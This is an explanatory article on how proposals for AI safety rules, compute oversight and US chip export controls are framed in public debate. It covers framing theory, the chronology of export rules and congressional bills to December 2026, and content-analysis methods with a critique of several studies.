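# How AI safety rules, compute oversight and chip export controls are framed in public debate

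## What a frame is, and which proposals are being framed

Governments can try to steer the development of advanced artificial intelligence by setting safety duties for the companies that build the most capable models, monitoring the computing power those companies use, and keeping the specialised chips that supply it away from rival countries. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to writing tighter limits into law. People describe such measures in competing ways, which researchers in political communication call frames. For example, a chip-tracking bill may be described as a guard against smuggling or as a back door, and an audit requirement as consumer protection or as red tape. A framing effect occurs when describing the same proposal differently changes people's opinions or behaviour.

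### The four functions of a frame

A much-cited definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*. On his account, writers and speakers frame a subject when they pick out certain parts of it and make those parts "more salient" than the rest, which promotes one reading of the subject. By salient he meant noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A complete frame has four functions:

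1. a definition of the problem: who is doing what, with what costs and benefits;
2. a diagnosis of the cause;
3. a moral judgment on those responsible and on what they have done;
4. a remedy, with a prediction of what it will achieve.

Entman's example was the cold war frame in American news about foreign affairs. Reporters who used it treated certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the rebels' "atheistic aggression" and commended American support for the other side. Few texts do all four. A senator who says only that China is catching up has defined a problem and left listeners to supply the cause, the moral judgment and the remedy, but on Entman's account that still counts as framing.

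What speakers leave out can matter as much as what they stress. Entman observed that in the American debate before the war over Kuwait, politicians and reporters argued over only two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war probably later. Hardly anyone argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so the idea gained few adherents and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. This is a stronger claim than that wording moves opinion on a given policy, because it concerns which policies people treat as possible at all.

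Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because readers interpret a text through ideas they already hold. A reader with strong views on civil liberties may reject a proposal even when it is described purely as a health measure.

### Equivalence and emphasis

In equivalence framing, a speaker puts the same facts in different words. The best-known case, which Entman retells, is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose A. A second version described the same two programmes in terms of deaths. In one, 400 people would die. In the other, there was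 a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time only 22 per cent chose the certain option, although saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die. The chapter *Equivalence and emphasis frames* also counts changes of unit as equivalence framing, such as restating a daily rate as a yearly one.

In emphasis framing, each version of a message stresses a different consideration, so the versions carry different information. Entman's example comes from survey research by Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock. A majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

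The difference affects what researchers can conclude from a framing effect. Someone who reverses a choice between two identical programmes has been inconsistent, but someone who favours testing after hearing about public health may have weighed a good reason they had not thought of before. The frames in the AI debate are mostly emphasis frames, so an experimenter who finds that a message about China lowers support for a safety rule cannot tell from that result alone whether the message misled people or gave them a relevant reason.

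### One audit rule under four descriptions

A hypothetical rule, simpler than the audit provisions that state legislators have drafted, requires every company that develops AI models above a set size to hire an outside auditor once a year. The auditor must publish a summary of whether the company follows its own safety plan. Four speakers describe the rule.

| Description | Problem | Cause | Judgment | Remedy |
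|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | People depend on AI products whose safety they cannot check | Developers mark their own work | A company that profits from the public owes it proof | Pass the rule |
| Red tape | Useful products arrive late and cost more | Legislators who regulate before they have evidence of harm | Officials are wasting the time of productive people | Reject the rule and rely on voluntary standards |
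| Help to China | The American lead in AI shrinks | Legislators who bind American companies and cannot bind Chinese ones | Weakening one's own side in a contest is reckless | Reject the rule, or wait until China accepts the same one |
| Protection for incumbents | A few companies dominate and newcomers cannot afford the audit | Large developers that lobbied for a rule they can easily bear | Using the law against competitors is unfair | Exempt newcomers, or reject the rule |

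The text of the rule is the same in every row, and all four descriptions could be accurate at once. An audit might catch safety failures, cost money, slow American companies a little and weigh most heavily on the smallest company that has to pay for one. The speakers disagree about which of these effects matters most and who is to blame for it.

The second and third speakers would vote the same way, but different amendments would win them over. Shorter forms and a single national standard might satisfy the one who complains of red tape, but they would do little for the one who worries about China, who would want an international agreement instead. The fourth speaker's argument is incomplete, because a rule that covers only the largest models already exempts most newcomers. It needs a further premise, such as that legislators will later lower the size threshold or that a promising newcomer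 will soon cross it.

People can also use the same frame label to support different remedies. A supporter of the audit could use the China frame to argue that auditors would find the weak security that lets Chinese spies steal American models. The problem and the moral judgment would be roughly the same as in the case against the audit, but the conclusion would be to vote for it.

Equivalence framing also applies here. If the audit costs $2 million a year and the company spends $1 billion a year, an opponent will describe the cost as $2 million every year, while a supporter will describe it as 0.2% of spending.

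### Arguments, slogans and false statements

A critic can test each premise of an argument, but a frame makes some premises prominent and leaves others unstated. The argument behind "help to China" in the audit case needs at least four premises: that American and Chinese developers are close enough for small delays to matter; that an audit causes a delay of that size; that Chinese developers face no comparable burden; and that a smaller American lead would do more harm than the audits prevent. A speaker who says that the rule helps China has usually asserted the first and third and left the other two unstated. One frame can also support opposite conclusions. Some American officials block chip sales to stay ahead of China, and others permit them for the same reason.

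A slogan is a short phrase that calls a frame to mind. Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, noted that a frame gains great force once its wording becomes the standard term, because anyone who then uses another word risks sounding uninformed. Bill titles are an obvious place to try to establish such a term. The name of the AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the chip bills now before Congress, abbreviates a title that includes the phrases "Weaponizable Advanced Technology" and "High-Risk Actors". The title therefore gives readers a problem and a judgment before they reach the bill's text.

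A frame is different from a false statement. If someone claims that the audit rule above forces companies to publish their source code, anyone can refute the claim by reading the rule. Reading the rule doesn't refute "red tape", since the rule does impose paperwork; a critic has to show that the description leaves out something more important. But frames also rest on factual claims, which can turn out to be false. In July 2025, Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* cited an earlier remark by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that there was "no evidence" of AI chips being diverted. The Business Times' opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says that Huang conceded under oath in December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had reached China. That undercut the people who called chip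 tracking a cure for an imaginary problem, though it didn't affect their objections about cost.

### Three families of proposals

Safety rules are legal duties on the developers of advanced AI models, such as testing a model before release, publishing a safety plan, reporting serious incidents or submitting to outside audits. A current example is the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with sponsors from both parties. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the November draft would set a national minimum for safeguards and generally leave states free to enforce laws at least as protective. Other proposals would instead override state laws on the subject, which lawyers call preemption.

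Compute oversight covers rules that let a government see or limit who uses large amounts of computing power, or compute. One form is a threshold above which companies must report their computing. Another is location verification, which uses technical methods to check which country or site a chip is in after it is sold.

Export controls limit what companies may sell abroad. The ones discussed here mainly cover AI chips and the machines that make them. The United States usually requires a company to apply for a licence from the Commerce Department, which may grant it, attach conditions or refuse.

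The three kinds of proposal overlap. For example, a law that makes chipmakers track exported chips uses compute oversight as a means of export control, which is one reason speakers can describe it so differently.

### US chip controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the export rules. The main steps are these.

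- **October 2022.** BIS placed controls on advanced computing chips, on computers that contain them and on chipmaking equipment, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts.
- **October 2023.** BIS revised and widened those rules. Controls from that year also reached more than 40 other countries, to hinder smuggling and give officials a better view of where chips were going.
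- **December 2024.** BIS added further limits on computing items and chipmaking equipment in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- **January 2025.** In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, and controlled the export of certain model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, summarised its aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions.
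- **May 2025.** The Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the diffusion rule and not enforce it. US allies and technology companies, Nvidia among them, had objected to the rule. The controls aimed at China stayed.
- **January 2026.** BIS eased its policy for certain chips bound for China and Macau. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials who had presumed that they would refuse a licence now judge each application on its merits. The text in the Federal Register sets conditions: shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume that goes to American customers, for example, and the buyer must screen its own users.
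- **November 2026.** BIS extended the controls to rented computing power and formally rescinded the diffusion rule.

The last step closed a gap in earlier rules, which stopped companies from shipping advanced chips to China or to Chinese-headquartered firms elsewhere. Those firms could still rent the same chips in data centres in third countries, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Since 19 November an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's operations per second with the size of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.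 The same limit applies to access by companies from about twenty other countries, including Russia and Iran.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign data centre may also need permission for chips it already has if it begins to rent them to such customers. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, with an exception for certain American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

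### Four chip bills

All of these rules came from the executive branch, which can loosen them, as it did in January 2026. The four bills would put parts of the policy into statute.

The AI Overwatch Act, which has changed a good deal between versions, concerns licences for chip sales to China and a few other countries. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require a separate licence for every covered sale. At least 30 days before approving one, officials would have to send Congress the application and certify, among other things, that the buyer will not support a foreign military and that American customers will not face a shortage. Congress could enact a joint resolution within that period to block the sale. The bill would also cancel existing licences and halt new ones until shortly after the administration delivers a national security strategy on the subject.

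The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) keeps the 30-day notice, has no blocking resolution, and adds an outright ban on a class of "restricted" chips. The main threshold for that class is 21,000 units of processing performance. An estimate that 750 H200s total 12 million units puts each chip at about 16,000, so the H200 would need a licence but escape the ban. The Senate text also requires an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" with a plan to "win the artificial intelligence race", so the frame is part of the bill's operative language. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the version negotiators accepted in December would bar sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.

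The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard.

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) concerns the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies ASML and Tokyo Electron build such machines. After the negotiating period, the administration would have to impose controls that apply directly to foreign companies. An earlier draft barred those companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the December version allows this with American permission.

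The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled chips where that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The November rule regulates the chips and the data centres that hold them, while this bill would give the department clear authority over the rental itself. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had yet to act as of November, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*. By 3 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the other three bills to the annual defence authorisation act (NDAA), which still needed a final vote.

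Even a brief summary of these bills involves choosing what to emphasise. FDD Action (2026), a national-security advocacy group, presents the House version of the Overwatch Act as the review that Congress has applied to arms sales since 1976, and adds that American firms should not have to queue behind foreign adversaries. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, describes the Senate version as a way to keep chips from speeding up China's military modernisation. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the Senate sponsor, says the bill affirms President Trump's own policy. All three accounts have support in the text, but they suit different audiences.

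### Who is speaking

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) sorts American discussion of AI policy from 2017 to 2019 into three frames. The innovation frame, found in national research strategies, presents AI as a source of growth, and its advocates want research money and training. The ethics frame, which civil society groups, academics and some companies have developed, stresses bias, rights and safety and tends to accompany calls for stricter regulation. The competition frame warns of losing to China and has supporters in both parties. Schiff adds that a separate "AI safety" frame has since gained ground.

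The groups that now argue over chips and safety rules do not correspond neatly to those three. In Congress, the leading advocates of tighter chip controls include the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and the Republicans Jim Banks, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar. Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the comparison to arms sales when he introduced the Overwatch Act, in the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025). Not all of his fellow Republicans supported him. Lawfare reports that the White House official in charge of AI criticised the bill and conservative influencers attacked it.

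Administration officials express different views. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, and Trump told reporters that his officials could favor either friendliness towards China or confrontation with it.

Companies make their case both directly and through associations. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has said that compulsory tracking could be costly. Nvidia led the lobbying against a chip bill in 2025, then announced in the week of Huang's testimony that it would require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software. AI developers have a different stake, since safety rules would bind them directly while chip controls mostly bind their suppliers and Chinese rivals. Think tanks, advocacy organisations, academics and journalists supply many of the phrases that the other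 groups repeat.

Foreign governments also take part in the debate. When the November rule appeared, Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said it closed "dangerous export control loopholes". China's foreign ministry, quoted in The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, called the same rule a typical example of economic coercion.

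## How researchers find and count frames in the AI debate

Researchers use content analysis to measure how common a frame is and whether it is becoming more common. They collect a body of texts, sort passages into categories using written rules, and count them. A few quotations can show that a congressman and a foreign ministry describe the same chip rule in opposite ways, but not how widespread either description is. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have used content analysis on parliamentary speeches, Senate hearings, European policy papers and about 10,000 public comments sent to the White House.

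### From texts to a count

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people in Congress describe chip tracking as part of a race with China. She first has to choose the texts. Floor speeches cover only the members who wanted to speak. Hearings add outside witnesses, but only those a committee invited. She also has to choose the dates, because a count that starts the week of a smuggling scandal will differ from one that stops the week before.

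The researcher then decides what counts as one item. If she counts whole speeches, a speech on farm policy with one remark about China may weigh as much as a speech about China, but if she counts single sentences, she will miss arguments that take more than one sentence to make.

Next, the researcher writes a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for doubtful cases. For the race frame, coders might mark "yes" if the speaker presents AI as a contest between countries that one side will win, and "no" if the speaker only mentions China, for instance as the place where smuggled chips ended up. Another method is to use a dictionary, a list of words such as "race", "lead" and "overtake" that software searches for. This is cheaper, faster and perfectly consistent, but it would also flag a speech about racial bias, or a speech by a senator who insists that AI is not a race.

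Codebooks and dictionaries start from frames the researcher already has in mind. Topic modelling software instead finds groups of words that tend to appear together, and the researcher reads typical texts from each group and names it. But a group such as "chip, export, licence, China" is a subject rather than a frame, because it would include speeches both for and against export controls.

Documents can be coded by people or by a language model, with the prompt serving as the model's codebook. A model can label thousands of documents at little cost, but its labels depend on the prompt and on the model used. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) criticize policymakers' use of commercial models to score AI bills for this reason. They add that every scoring scheme contains value choices, so the best a researcher can do is make those choices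 visible.

The last step is counting the frames, and raw totals can be misleading. If 20 of 100 speeches use the race frame one year and 40 of 400 use it the next, the count has doubled but the share has fallen from 20% to 10%. Because talk about AI has grown so much, the raw count of almost every frame has probably risen.

### Cohen's kappa

A count is worth little if a second person with the same codebook would have got a different one. Researchers therefore have two coders label the same sample and compare the results. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but two people who labelled at random would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

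κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on every item and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

In an invented example, two coders read 50 statements about chip tracking and decide whether each one uses the race frame.

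| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Coder A: no | 2 | 36 | 38 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 50 |

They agree on 8 + 36 = 44 statements, so observed agreement is pₒ = 44/50 = 0.88. Coder A says "yes" 24% of the time and Coder B 20% of the time. By chance they would both say "yes" on 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.048 of the statements and both say "no" on 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.608, so chance agreement is pₑ = 0.656. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65. Many researchers would want a kappa nearer 0.8, though any pass mark is a convention.

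Correcting for chance matters most when a frame is rare. Suppose the coders again agree on 44 of the 50 statements, but both say "yes" to only one, and each says "yes" to three others that the other coder rejects. Raw agreement is still 88%, but chance agreement rises to about 85% and kappa falls to 0.18. Most of their agreement is on statements without the race frame, and they agree on only one of the seven that either coder marked as having it.

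A high kappa shows only that the coders applied the rules the same way. If the codebook told them to count every mention of China as a race frame, they might agree perfectly and still count passages that don't describe AI as a race.

Imperfect agreement between coders can be enough to support a modest claim. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two people read 400 sentences that contained a word associated with danger, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. They judged whether each sentence presented AI as the source of the danger, as protection against it, or as neither. They agreed on more than 75% of the sentences, though that figure includes some agreement by chance. Despite their disagreements, both found a similar rise in the share of sentences that presented AI as the danger, from 35% to 64% for one coder and from 31% to 67.5% for the other.

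### Four legislatures and the EU's policy papers

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison, covering speeches from the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly between 2014 and 2024. It combines language-processing software with qualitative content analysis. Talk about AI rose steeply in all four legislatures after ChatGPT appeared, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation, but politicians' emphasis varied a good deal. Americans focused on defence, while members of the European Parliament stressed ethical governance. Singaporean politicians discussed AI in terms of economic innovation and preparing the workforce. Swiss politicians said little about AI and mainly discussed regulation.

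Suter and colleagues attribute these differences to national and geopolitical priorities. Those priorities are probably part of the explanation, but the four bodies also have different jobs. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, while the European Parliament has no army and spent several of those years on an AI law. Their transcripts would therefore differ even if American and European legislators held the same views.

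*Post-GPT Policy*, by Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025), examines how Europeans talk about risk. The project's data repository, *corpora of ai discourse 2020 2024*, lists 806 documents from 2021 to 2023: 432 news articles and 374 other texts related to policy. The period covers the arrival of ChatGPT and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act, its general law on AI. The researchers combined software with close reading and found an emphasis on cybersecurity, education and AI literacy, what happens when risks occur at scale, and the uneven distribution of computing power between regions. In these European texts, having too little computing power is a risk, whereas in Washington it mostly comes up as something to keep from a rival.

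Two further studies suggest that European governments have moved from principles and promises towards enforcement. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) applies a topic model to EU texts from before and after the AI Act. The earlier texts, including an expert group's work from 2019 and 2020, present ethical AI as an aspiration. The later ones cover documentation, risk assessment and who in the supply chain has to do what. Risk and data protection are prominent throughout. Chirita et al. (2026) found a similar shift in the national AI strategies of EU member states, which have come to emphasise economic opportunity less and governance, compliance and risk management more.

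Some of this shift comes from a change of genre. The expert group wrote non-binding guidelines to promote an unfamiliar idea, while the later documents explain a statute, so different wording is to be expected. The topic model measured a real change in what EU bodies write, but not necessarily a change in what anyone thinks about AI.

### The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, asked which ideas about AI witnesses and senators shared, and which policies those ideas ruled out. The study covered six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach marked passages of one to six lines, wrote memos on the assumptions in them and grouped the passages into three themes.

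The first theme is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that his company's tools might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification. Leach sees a pattern here of executives speculating and senators repeating the speculation as fact.

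The second theme is that AI is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Blumenthal said of experts' calls to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Two of those experts, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified in this series of hearings and had signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months. Blumenthal dismissed the idea as unlikely without arguing that it would be bad, much as American politicians treated negotiation over Kuwait in Entman's example.

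Leach calls the third theme AI nationalism. Its premises are that American companies build technology that carries American values, and that light regulation is one of those values. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia, contrasted America's market-driven tradition with China's state-driven approach and Europe's rights-driven one, and warned senators not to copy China. Senator Amy Klobuchar spoke of an "American way of putting things in place". Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself.

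Leach says the speakers cast alternatives as everything "from infeasible to anti-American". The quotations support "infeasible" better than "anti-American". Blumenthal said outright that a pause would not happen, but nobody Leach quotes calls strict regulation un-American, and Gupta granted that "something needs to be done". The quotations only imply that charge, by presenting the market-driven approach as the American one. The inference is reasonable, but another coder might not draw it. The gold-rush passage is also ambiguous. Blumenthal was complaining that there were no rules and too few people to enforce them, which a coder using a different codebook would count as a call for regulation.

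Leach coded alone and reports no check on whether another coder would agree. The paper gives typical examples of each theme rather than frequencies, so "frequently" reflects one careful reader's judgment. The count of witnesses also depends on definitions. Leach writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but the paper's appendix lists 21 people. It labels eight of them simply as technology industry, three as industry combined with academia or ethics research, and two as former industry employees. Industry's share of the witnesses is 38% if only the first group counts and 62% if all three do.

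### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan, and in April it published the 10,068 replies. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, read 45 of them closely and used a Google language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to label the full set. The prompt asked for each submitter's type of institution and for up to two of six "worldviews":

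- *Accelerationists* want speed and deregulation.
- *Responsible AI advocates* stress fairness, transparency and accountability.
- *Open AI innovators* favour open-source models and shared data.
- *Safety advocates* worry about catastrophic and long-term risks.
- *Public interest AI* covers rights, consent and equitable outcomes.
- *National security hawks* treat AI as a strategic asset.

Gemini also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from what the researchers call civil society.

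Companies broadly agreed that the United States should lead in AI and that Congress should override the "patchwork" of state laws, but otherwise their positions differed. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon leaned accelerationist, and the venture capital firms even more so. Microsoft and IBM wrote more about trust and documentation, though they preferred voluntary standards. Anthropic was the main company to press for safety requirements, asking for mandatory tests of models that might threaten national security.

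The civil society groups in the close reading instead wanted bias audits with legal force, ways for people to seek redress, public comment before agencies buy AI systems, and freedom for states to experiment. Carvão and colleagues write that industry asks whether AI can be built safely, while civil society asks for whom it would be safe. Companies rarely mentioned discrimination.

This contrast is convincing for the organisations that the researchers read closely. It is less convincing for the automated count, where "civil society" includes private individuals, governments, every trade association and any large company outside the technology sector. The category therefore covers PepsiCo, JPMorgan Chase and the US Chamber of Commerce. The filter also removed a comment that said AI has "no place in the future of America" and called it a scam, because the comment offered officials nothing to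 act on. That is reasonable for the researchers' purposes, but such a filter makes blunt opposition look rarer than it was. The comments are also not the "representative snapshot of America's opinions" that the paper calls them, since people chose whether to write.

To check Gemini's labels, Carvão and colleagues compared them with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on about 99% of institution types and about 85% of worldviews. High agreement on institution types is unsurprising because civil society makes up 97% of the final data. Two models that each used that label 97% of the time would agree on about 95% of comments by chance. On that assumption, 99% agreement gives a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of roughly 0.8. For worldviews, kappa depends on how evenly the models spread their labels. Assuming one label per comment, 85% agreement would give a kappa of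 about 0.82 if all six worldviews were equally common, but about 0.57 if one applied to four-fifths of the comments and the other five shared the rest.

The researchers then refined the prompt, so both percentages describe an earlier version. Two language models trained on similar text may also misread a comment in the same way, so a sample coded by people would have been a better test.

### Where the findings agree and where they can't be compared

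The studies agree on two broad points. First, attention to AI jumped in legislatures and the press after ChatGPT's release. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) finds the same increase in Swedish articles from January 2023. Second, American policy debate heavily emphasizes national strength. Suter and colleagues found this in congressional speeches, Leach in testimony, and Carvão and colleagues in comments from industry. Because they used three different methods, the finding is unlikely to result from any one codebook.

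This agreement can't be reduced to a single number because the studies' categories don't match. Suter and colleagues treat ethics and regulation together as the main force behind the surge in debate, while the topic model of EU texts separates them and finds a shift from ethics to legal enforcement. The meaning of "risk" also varies. Kajava and colleagues include a regional shortage of computing power. *Setting the AI Agenda* sorts articles into short-term risk, long-term risk and no risk, and classifies most as no risk.

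The table gives the label that the invented sentence "America must invest in AI or fall behind China" would probably receive under each of five schemes.

| Study | Categories | Probable label |
|---|---|---|
| Carvão and colleagues | Six worldviews | National security hawk |
| Leach | Benefits, inevitability, AI nationalism | AI nationalism |
| *Setting the AI Agenda* | Short-term, long-term or no risk | No risk |
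| *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* | AI as danger, as protection, or neutral | None, unless the sentence contains a danger word |
| Anthis and colleagues | Debates over method, mind and morality | Morality, on the side of speeding up |

One of the Swedish study's examples of "no risk" is an article arguing that Sweden must invest to avoid falling behind other countries. The last row refers to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which combined topic models of newspaper articles and tweets with 57 interviews with AI professionals. Its frames concern how developers make AI, what kind of mind AI has and whether to speed up or slow down its development. Most arguments about chips and audits would fall into the third group, so the scheme would do little to distinguish them. Zhumadilov, in *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, notes that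 scholars still dispute how to measure political frames.

### Export controls

None of these studies counts frames in the export-control debate separately. The Harvard prompt comes closest, because it lists "export control" as a phrase typical of a national security hawk and instructs the model to choose that label for comments about a global AI race.

That rule records a comment's subject but not its position. Anthropic asked the White House to strengthen controls on computing power and warned that the theft of a single advanced model could "collapse the export control regime". Meta opposed controls on openly released models, saying they would weaken the United States and help China. Carvão and colleagues discuss both companies under the heading of national security hawks, so a large share of hawks among the comments would not show that commenters wanted tighter controls. Their prompt also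 gives "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, so some talk of a race with China could be classed as accelerationist instead.

The Conference Board, a business research group, read the same set of comments without coding them and found technology companies divided over chip export controls. Some wanted the Biden administration's diffusion rule made stricter. Others thought it too complex, harmful to American chipmakers and likely to push other countries towards foreign suppliers. The review is useful for identifying the arguments, but it doesn't count how often each one appeared.

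A proper count would need two codes for each statement, one for the frame and one for the position. If 60 of 100 statements about chip sales used the race frame, for example, a researcher who coded only frames would report that the race frame dominates. If she also coded positions, she might find that 33 of the 60 speakers wanted to block sales and 27 wanted to permit them, so the frame was nearly useless for predicting a speaker's position.

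In *Justifying AI Regulation*, Kajava, Gonzalez Torres and colleagues (2025) studied responses to the EU's proposed AI Act from companies, academics, public bodies and campaign groups, and found that these groups used similar justifications for different ends.

### Why frequent frames may not be influential

A frame's frequency does not necessarily show its influence on policy. Even if most companies talk about American leadership and the government then adopts a plan for it, the companies may not have persuaded the government. President Trump had already ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in January 2025, before anyone had sent a comment, so the commenters were responding to a frame the government had already chosen. Many may have used it because they thought officials wanted to hear it. *Justifying AI Regulation* similarly explains its own finding by suggesting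 that the parties may recognise which justifications are thought to be effective and choose them tactically. In that case, a frame is common because its audience already accepts it, and the count measures the audience's influence on the speakers.

The hearings Leach studied show how hard it is to tell who took an idea from whom. The paper describes senators taking up ideas that industry representatives put forward, and its quotations about the promise of a cancer cure do come in that order. But Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and Dally didn't use the image until the third. Most likely neither got it from the other, since the phrase is a cliché.

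A count also gives every text the same weight. The 16 comments from the largest technology companies are less than 0.2% of those that Carvão and colleagues kept, but that share does not measure the companies' influence on the plan.

To show that a frame influenced people, a researcher needs evidence about what happened to them after they encountered it. Dates help, and Schiff has used them to compare the public's tweets about AI with those of members of Congress. But an event such as the release of ChatGPT may have influenced both groups, one slightly later than the other. An experimenter can rule that out by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions.

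## What speakers mean by "AI safety"

A count of "AI safety" mentions may combine four different meanings. Some speakers mean preventing a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system. Others mean stopping harms that AI already causes, including discrimination, fraud and abuse. Security officials mean keeping dangerous capabilities away from criminals and hostile states. Some critics think the term is a cover for censorship or political bias.

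Under the hypothetical audit rule, what the auditor checks would depend on what "safety" means. The auditor might test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, whether it turns down loan applicants because of their race, whether foreign spies could steal it, or whether it refuses to discuss lawful opinions. A model could pass any one of these tests and fail the other three.

### Four uses of one word

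Worry that AI could cause a catastrophe is as old as the field. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Today it is common among researchers who try to make advanced systems follow human intentions. It also shaped SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that aimed to stop certain AI models from causing mass casualties or huge financial losses, but never became law. People who use "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe tend to favour tests before release, published safety plans and thresholds that single out the most powerful models. These rules don't address harm from small systems, such as a badly designed program that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits.

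Civil rights advocates and many academics are more concerned with that program. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights listed "Safe and Effective Systems" as its first principle, under which it called for narrow use of data, independent audits and protection against discrimination. Wang compares this to conventional safety science, which tries to keep risk acceptably low while a product is in normal use. This approach leads to bias audits, ways to appeal decisions and bans on particular uses. These rules deal less well with harms that nobody has seen yet or that arise only when someone deliberately misuses a model.

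National security officials usually see people as the danger: terrorists, hackers and foreign governments. They want to test whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, protect American models from theft and check foreign ones for back doors. Export controls also fit this view. Wang argues that chip controls are mostly about competition with China, but become a safety measure once people regard a Chinese lead in AI as dangerous. This view leaves out discrimination and gives officials little reason to examine what their own security agencies do with AI.

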